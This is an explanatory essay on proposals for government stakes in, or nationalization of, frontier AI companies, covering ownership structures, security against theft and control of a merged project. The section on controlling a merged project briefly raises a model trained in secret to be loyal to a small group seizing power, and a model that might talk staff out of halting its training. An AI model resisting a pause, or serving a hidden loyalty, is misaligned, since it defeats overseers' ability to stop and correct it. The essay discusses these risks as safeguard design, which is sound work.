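The bill also gives the government votes. A commission of seven presidential appointees, with no more than four from one party, would vote the shares and place representatives on each board in proportion to the stake. With half the votes, the commission could block almost anything, and in practice it could often win outright because some private shareholders never vote. If it also appointed half the directors, the board could deadlock, and nobody would clearly have the right to decide matters that no rule covers.

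Reason reports that companies with other businesses would have to spin off their AI work, and that the new AI companies couldn't share staff or financing with non-AI companies. Google DeepMind would therefore have to leave Alphabet, whose advertising profits help pay for DeepMind's research. These rules might change the industry more than the commission's votes would.

Sanders wants a public stake to bring both money and control. He argues that the public should share AI's proceeds because the technology rests on humanity's collective knowledge, and Common Dreams' *Sanders Introduces Bill to 'Thwart Big Tech Oligarchs' Via 50% Public Stake* quotes him as saying that Americans "must have the ability to slow it down". His bill had not passed by early December. Some on the left want full public ownership instead.

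These aims call for different kinds of shares. The state needs only a claim on dividends, or a cash tax, to share in a company's profit. Slowing the company down takes votes or a veto, and neither has to come with any profit. Under a proposal that combines the two aims, investors give up profit for a security power that the state could have obtained without taking any.

### A referee with money on the game

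Suppose the government had owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic in June 2026. The export-control letter that led Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 would have helped a rival in which the government held a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. Even if officials had acted only on the evidence, Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt it. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares a government that owns shares in companies it regulates to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

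If the government held a stake in every company, it would not be tempted to favor one, but it would still be tempted to go easy on all of them, since an order delaying a dangerous model would also cut the value of the public's shares. Politicians notice how much such shares are worth. Trump told *Time* that the Intel stake had made the government about $60 billion. The holding's value peaked at $61 billion before a fall in the stock reduced it to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*.

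Kalash proposes giving the public non-voting shares, held in a separate fund. Officials then couldn't use the shares to tell a company what its models may say. The proposal is less effective against financial conflicts of interest, because the regulators would work for a president whose voters receive the dividends.

A better defense of government stakes is that the Treasury already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, about four times what a 5% stake would earn, and few people think this disqualifies the government from regulating business. The comparison supports equal stakes across the industry, since the tax also applies to every company, but it doesn't justify a stake in OpenAI alone.

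To keep the fund independent, Sanders would make commissioners sell their own holdings in the companies concerned and would limit each party's seats, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Bernie Sanders wants every American to get a $1,000 check*. But in 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump dismiss members of several supposedly independent commissions while their lawsuits continued. Norway has a stronger safeguard because its oil fund invests only abroad, so it never owns shares in a company that Norway's own regulators supervise at home. An American fund could get some of the same protection by selling its AI shares over a few years and buying a broad mix of other investments.

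### China's one percent

In 2021 a company backed by China's internet regulator and other state bodies bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. The stake came with the right to name one of the subsidiary's three directors, and the seat went to an official with a background in propaganda. In early 2023 a state fund took 1% of an Alibaba subsidiary, also with a board seat. Chinese officials call these holdings special management shares and seem to have wanted them mainly to supervise news and video. ByteDance and Alibaba have since become two of the country's leading AI developers.

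A state that appoints one of a company's three directors can't outvote the other two, but they have good reason to listen to its director because the state can withdraw the company's licences. The seat also lets officials hear of plans early and object before they become public.

The Communist Party can also influence companies through party organizations inside them. Party rules call for one wherever at least three members work, and Chinese company law requires firms to accommodate it. In state-owned companies, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, it usually has no such formal power, though its secretary may also be a senior manager. Outsiders can rarely tell how much influence the secretary has.

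The strongest controls on Chinese AI companies have not depended on the state owning shares. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travel to the United States. Reports soon followed that some employees of DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models had just startled American investors, had to hand in their passports. Travel limits like these keep Chinese researchers from joining foreign employers, whereas American export controls can deny foreign researchers access to a model.

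Manus, a maker of AI agents founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 to get beyond the Chinese government's control. That December, Meta agreed to buy it for more than $2 billion, and China's commerce ministry began examining whether the sale broke the country's rules on exporting technology. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that two of the founders couldn't leave China, and in April the state planning agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it. The Chinese state overrode the owners' decision to sell even though it owned no part of the company.

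A 1% share is therefore probably a poor measure of Beijing's control over a company. A government that held 1% of an American company, without a special board seat or a threat behind the stake, would have about as much say as a pension fund.

### Why France bought Atos's supercomputers

France stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1996 and now relies on simulations. The computers that run them come from Bull, which was long part of the French technology company Atos. By 2024 Atos owed nearly €5 billion, and the government feared that creditors or a foreign buyer would take over the supercomputer business.

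The French state first negotiated a golden share in Bull to protect the most sensitive work. The state could use it to block an unwelcome sale, but Atos still lacked the money to invest. In July 2025 the state agreed to buy the advanced computing business for up to €410 million, including payments that depended on later results, and it completed the purchase in 2026. Atos kept most of its other activities, which the state did not want to run.

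France got full control of a business whose products few others could supply, for well below 1% of what investors were offering for OpenAI. Its reasons resemble those for nationalizing Sheffield Forgemasters, whose owner could no longer pay for what the armed forces needed. British Steel followed a similar path, from emergency orders to state ownership.

### The size of stake that moves decisions

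In the American cases, ordinary or preferred shareholdings of up to about 15% did not give the state power over any company decision. Officials got their way with Intel by withholding money before the government owned any shares. A stake of this size can still tempt officials to meddle, and it gives them a reason to help the company against its rivals.

A golden share, however small, gives the state control over only the decisions it names. Under such a share, US Steel had to keep running a mill it wanted to idle, but its managers still set prices and choose customers. A single board seat gives the state no control by itself, but it becomes powerful when the state can also punish the company, as it can in China.

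A state with more than half the votes can normally choose the directors and, through them, the managers. None of the cases shows what happens between 15% and 50%, though an investor with 30% can often win elections when the other shares are spread among many holders. The government's stake in AIG, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac was 79.9%, but officials could give orders before casting any votes. A majority wouldn't necessarily make the company part of the government for constitutional purposes, because the *Lebron* test also depends on how the company was created and whether the control is permanent. A shareholder can also lose its votes, as Wingtech did when a Dutch court put its Nexperia shares under an administrator.

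Owning most of the shares in a frontier AI company may not be enough to control it. Since a restructuring in October 2025, a nonprofit foundation with roughly a quarter of OpenAI's stock has had the right to appoint the company's whole board. Anthropic gave a trust with no financial interest in the company the power to elect most of its directors. A government that bought 51% of the ordinary shares in either company might still be unable to choose the board, unless it also bought out those special rights or passed a law to override them. Reason reports that Sanders's bill would override limits in company charters on issuing the new stock.

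For security purposes, a golden share in each company would be cheaper than an ordinary stake and more narrowly targeted. It could require federal consent to publish model weights, move them abroad or sell the company to a foreign buyer, and leave all other decisions to the existing directors. Congress could instead write the same vetoes into law for every frontier company. The government would then have no shares to profit from, and no company would have to negotiate the vetoes on its own.

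## Would taking over the AI companies achieve what its supporters want?

A golden share would let the government veto a few decisions at an AI company. Some writers want the government to take over the companies completely, and others only expect it to. The aims of a takeover include keeping models away from Chinese spies, taking a dangerous technology out of billionaires' hands, and rescuing useful laboratories that can't make money. A takeover that served one of these aims could easily defeat another.

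### Who wants a takeover, and who only expects one

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some kind of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task. He thought superintelligence, which would far surpass people, would soon follow and give whoever had it a decisive military advantage, and that no startup could handle it.

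Theft is central to Aschenbrenner's argument. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that the United States would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. The 24 months ended in June 2026, and public evidence can't show whether he was right. jhallard put the American lead at about seven months in early 2026, but Chinese companies could have stayed that close through their own research.

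It isn't clear whether Aschenbrenner's project would be nationalization. Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls it the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history. *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders*, from Faster, Please!, describes a voluntary consortium of AI companies and cloud providers that the government would orchestrate. If officials made the decisions that no agreement covered, the state would control the companies even though they had all joined by choice.

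National security journalist Spencer Ackerman demands a government takeover in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026), calling AI a weapon of mass destruction that a handful of oligarchs shouldn't own. He notes that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, yet goes on developing it. Some readers thought Ackerman wanted to bail the companies out. He replied in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. The Act currently doesn't allow this because it no longer covers seizures, and the Constitution requires the government to pay for what it seizes.

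Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, would wait for the companies to fail before nationalizing them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), they argue that frontier models are very expensive, lose their value within months and face free competitors. If investors give up on the companies, Schneier and Sanders want the government to split each one in two. The research side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centers would operate like a public water or power utility. They expect public laboratories to be more open, carry no advertising and waste less electricity on rival training runs.

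Investors haven't given up on AI companies yet. Goble's *Socialism Promises Equality. Fascism Demands Obedience. Both Oppose Liberty* reports that on November 18, 2026, Anthropic priced its first public share sale at $83 a share, above the expected range, and sold 980 million shares. That comes to about $81 billion. OpenAI has postponed its own sale, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026).

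Around the start of March 2026, as the Pentagon was blacklisting Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI said publicly that he had long thought "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". Futurism presented him as expecting nationalization, but also quoted him as saying it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory".

Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, a software company with large military contracts, warned his industry that if Silicon Valley planned to take everyone's white-collar jobs and also snub the military, it would be nationalized. He has called for a partnership between the state and the software industry, not state ownership. In September he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic were talking about government intervention to escape lawsuits, including over copyright. Nationalization would help with that, because copyright holders would have to sue the United States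 instead. But Il Foglio points out that neither OpenAI's Sam Altman nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei had mentioned nationalization in their recent calls for more state involvement.

### The case against

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in June 2026 against both full nationalization and government shareholdings. He says nobody knows in advance which designs will work, and the way to find out is to let many people compete. Under government ownership, he argues, officials would choose the winners and companies would work to please them. He also fears that politicians would decide what models may output. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

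Thierer's best examples are of regulators doing harm without owning the companies they regulate. He cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled private airlines' routes and fares so badly that its chairman, Alfred Kahn, helped abolish it. He also cites Brendan Carr, the communications regulator, who has threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage. These examples are good evidence against giving officials wide discretion, but they count against a loose permit system almost as much as against a takeover.

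Nationalization also faces an objection from the left. Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues that bosses want AI because it makes labor cheap, and that a new owner would not alter that. This seems right about jobs. An insurer that replaces its clerks with a model will do so whether it rents the model from OpenAI or the government, unless the government refuses to rent it out.

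Cheng and Katzke offer a forecast. In 2024 they gave three reasons why Washington would treat full nationalization as a last resort:

- Policymakers believe that private competition gave the country its lead, and would fear losing it.
- The obstacles are enormous. Google's and Meta's AI laboratories are woven into the rest of their businesses, and Nvidia, whose chips they depend on, was already worth $3 trillion.
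- The government can meet its security goals with a combination of lesser measures, at lower cost and with less of a fight.

The first reason has weakened since then. The administration bought a stake in Intel and got Fable 5 taken offline, which shows it is willing to intervene. The third has held up better, because in 2026 officials used letters, threats and a blacklist against Anthropic but didn't buy or seize it.

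The table separates what each person expects from what each one wants.

| | Will the government take over? | Should it? |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, in some form, by 2027 or 2028 | Yes, reluctantly |
| Cheng and Katzke | Only as a last resort | No position |
| Ackerman | No forecast | Yes, without paying |
| Schneier and Sanders | No forecast | Yes, if the companies fail |
| Altman | Not very likely | Perhaps |
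| Karp | Yes, if the industry takes jobs and snubs the military | No, he prefers partnership |
| Thierer | No forecast | No |

People often argue that a single state project is coming anyway, so everyone should help design a good one. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note from the research organization Forethought, accepts that reasoning but doubts that a single project is inevitable. Training runs are getting more expensive, which favors fewer projects. But if AGI earns *R* in total and costs each project *C* to develop, two projects that split the revenue equally can both make a profit as long as *R*/2 is greater than *C*. A government can also be deeply involved through contracts without merging the companies.

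### Would one guarded project leak less?

*America's Superintelligence Project (2025)* claims that Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every American frontier company. If so, merging the companies might help, since there would be fewer security systems to get wrong. Suppose four companies each have a 10% chance of losing their best model to a spy in a given year, and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one loses its model is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, so a merged project would be safer if its own risk were below 34%. In reality the same spies would use the same methods on all four companies, so the combined risk is somewhere between 10% and 34%, and the merged project's risk would have to be below that lower figure.

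A single project would also be a more tempting target. Forethought expects it to be harder to steal from, but expects China to try harder and sooner. Merging might therefore do more to stop criminals and weaker states than to stop China. A very large project could be easier to get into than several small ones, because it would have more buildings and staff.

The government has a mixed record of keeping secrets. The Army guarded the Manhattan Project closely, yet the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed details of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the National Security Agency, and other hackers soon used one of them in an attack that disrupted British hospitals. Like model weights, those tools were computer files, and they leaked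 from an agency that specializes in security.

Aschenbrenner's worry about theft is therefore a good argument for much stronger security, but a weaker one for government ownership. Forethought sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't guard several companies or make them meet strict standards. But its researchers say they aren't security experts, and they might change their minds if it turned out that only one project could be made secure enough.

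### Would merging the companies end the race?

Companies that race each other may skimp on safety. Merging them into one project would remove most of the pressure to do so, though teams inside the project could still compete. It would also remove some benefits of competition. Rival companies look for flaws in each other's models, and some publish safety research to look more responsible than the others. Forethought thinks regulation could curb the worst of the racing without a merger.

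Some people who fear AGI see another advantage in a single project, because fewer projects might mean fewer chances for somebody to build a system that nobody can control. A government bureaucracy would probably also work more slowly, which they would welcome but Aschenbrenner would not.

The effect on China is harder to predict. Pooling all the American chips could speed up research and lengthen the American lead. A longer lead would help safety by giving the United States more time to stop and fix a dangerous model before a rival caught up. With a seven-month lead and a rival that never slows down, it could stop for at most seven months. But China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal American model weights, or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips. Forethought's best guess is that the race would get worse.

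Whether a takeover would achieve its supporters' aims also depends on why the government starts the project. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a program on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. The leaders of such a program would find it hard to tell Congress that they had decided to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore wants a government project to keep open the option of giving up the race, and to develop ways for rival countries to check each other's compliance with an agreement to slow down. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project run jointly by several governments, which addresses racing between states more directly, but Forethought doesn't plan to continue most of that work.

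### Who would control the project?

Forethought concludes, with much hesitation, that merging Western AGI development into one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. No rival company would have the expertise to expose abuses. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. A president could also keep tight control of one project more easily than of five. In the worst case, a small group could use the project to seize power permanently, perhaps with a model they had secretly trained to be loyal to them.

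Hastings-Woodhouse has designed the most detailed safeguards for a project of this kind. A new model would go through these steps:

1. Before training, the technical team makes a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe. It makes another after the main stage of training, another before anyone uses the model inside the project, and another whenever the model is to get more access or permissions.
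2. A separate team estimates the probability of a catastrophe.
3. A civilian board of technical experts votes, and the project can go ahead only with a supermajority. Congress would give the board's decisions legal force.
4. Any member of the technical staff who sees a danger can have training stopped at once. A duty officer carries out the request and stays away from the model, so that the model can't talk the officer out of it. A longer pause needs approval from more senior people, and finally from the board.
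5. Staff who disagree with a decision can challenge it anonymously through a representative.

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet make a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed these rules would probably have to pause. Pausing would be sensible if AGI is as dangerous as she fears, but the project could then lose the race it was set up to win.

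Her board would also do little to stop a president from misusing the project. She limits it to technical safety as far as possible, and her proposals do not cover the concentration of power. The board could therefore reject an unsafe model, but not a safe one that officials wanted to use against their opponents. She suggests that the president and Senate appoint its members, much as they appoint nuclear safety officials. President Trump's dismissals of commissioners in 2025 suggest that such a board might not stay independent for long.

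Forethought suggests restricting the project's lobbying and letting many companies adapt and sell its models. But Forethought's researchers worry that a very powerful project could ignore the restrictions on it. Such rules are also easier to repeal than competing companies are to abolish.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to public ownership, since a few unelected executives already hold much of this power. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023 for not being consistently candid, and he returned within days. Ackerman is right to distrust that kind of check. But he also objects to AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, and nationalization would put them entirely under its control.

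The government could own the companies without merging them. In 1952 it opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to compete with Los Alamos, and it has owned both ever since. Two or three public AI laboratories would preserve some competition and keep some expertise outside any one team, but the same president would be in charge of all of them.

### What the government could not seize

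The government can take possession of data centers, chips, training data and a copy of the weights, but not tacit knowledge, the know-how that people can't fully write down. jhallard describes frontier research as full of such knowledge. There is no formula for a good model, experiments succeed for reasons nobody understands, and researchers make expensive decisions in a hurry, partly on instinct. Meta hired leading researchers from its rivals for pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars, and by early 2026 it still hadn't caught up with the top American companies.

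Many of the most important researchers are rich enough to quit without another job lined up. California, where most of them work, generally doesn't enforce agreements that keep employees from joining a competitor.

jhallard uses a thought experiment to trace what would happen after the government forced a company to hand over a model. On the first day, the government has one of the best models in the world. Within three months, other companies have better ones. Within a year, skilled amateurs may be running something better on their own machines. These times are an insider's guesses, not measurements, but they fit with Schneier and Sanders' view that models lose their value in months.

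The government needs the next model to keep up, so it puts more pressure on the company. Three or four senior people leave within a month, and replacing them slows down everyone else. Investors worry about political interference and put in less money. Customers move to better products, and the company loses the usage data it needs to improve its models. Officials end up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

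Much of this damage happens before the government seizes anything, because researchers and investors also react to threats. That complicates Cheng and Katzke's claim that lesser measures do less harm.

The importance of keeping a model up to date depends on its purpose. A model that plans deliveries of spare parts can be a year old and still useful, and the armed forces often care more about reliability than about having the newest version. In cyberwarfare, an opponent with a slightly better model could be a serious problem. Aschenbrenner's project would need the best model, so it would need the researchers.

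Researchers might stay if they believed in the work. Many physicists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first, but most of the senior ones left Los Alamos within months of the end of the war. Ackerman's plan would give researchers little reason to stay, because confiscation would wipe out their shares in the companies too. Schneier and Sanders would bring pay into line with the civil service and let anyone who objected leave. That might still work, because they have in mind a market crash, after which few private employers could offer more.

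The researchers' bargaining power may not last. Every frontier company is trying to automate its research, and jhallard thinks a government could control a company that depends on 15 executives much more easily than one that depends on 200 researchers. A government that waited might be able to take over a company without destroying it, but by then the model might be powerful enough to make the concentration of power a far more serious problem.

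### Arrangements short of a takeover

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It directs the Energy Department to connect its 17 national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data and use them to train models and AI agents for research in fields such as fusion energy, new materials and biotechnology. The department soon signed agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The companies supply tools and expertise but keep their shareholders, managers and other customers. The Mission gives the government more AI of its own but no power over what the companies train or release.

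The government could set up a national laboratory for AI, which it would own and a contractor would run, as at Los Alamos. The laboratory could train models for classified work under much better security than a company's, and no one would quit over a forced takeover, because everyone there would have chosen the job. But it would compete with the private companies for the same few researchers, and those companies would continue to operate independently of it.

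Forethought sketches a more ambitious version in which a central project does only the safety tests and the first, most expensive stage of training. The project would then have to share models close to the frontier with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell them to the public.

In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim looks to the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public power company. In 1921 Henry Ford offered to buy government factories in Alabama and lease the dam beside them. Congress turned him down, and the dam later became part of the Authority. Kim reports growing calls for similar public management of computing power, electricity and data. A public supplier can still lead to a takeover of sorts. After years of competing with the Authority, a private utility sold its Tennessee business to the Authority and local governments in 1939 for about $78 million.

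| Arrangement | Protects the companies' weights? | Takes decisions away from private owners? | Provides AI without a profit motive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict security rules for companies | Yes, if enforced | Only about security | No |
| Genesis Mission | No | No | For scientific research |
| National laboratory for AI | Only those it holds | No | Yes, if it serves the public |
| Public computing utility | Only those it stores | Only about access to computing power | Partly |
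| One merged state project | Perhaps | Yes | Yes, if officials choose to |

Strict rules and guarded government data centers could give Aschenbrenner much of the security he wants, but not the single national effort to reach superintelligence first. Schneier and Sanders could have a public laboratory without waiting for OpenAI to collapse, and Schneier argued for a public alternative to the big companies in an earlier essay, *On the Need for an AI Public Option*. The partnership Karp wants already exists in the Genesis Mission and in military contracts. Ackerman is the hardest to satisfy without a takeover, because he objects to private ownership itself.
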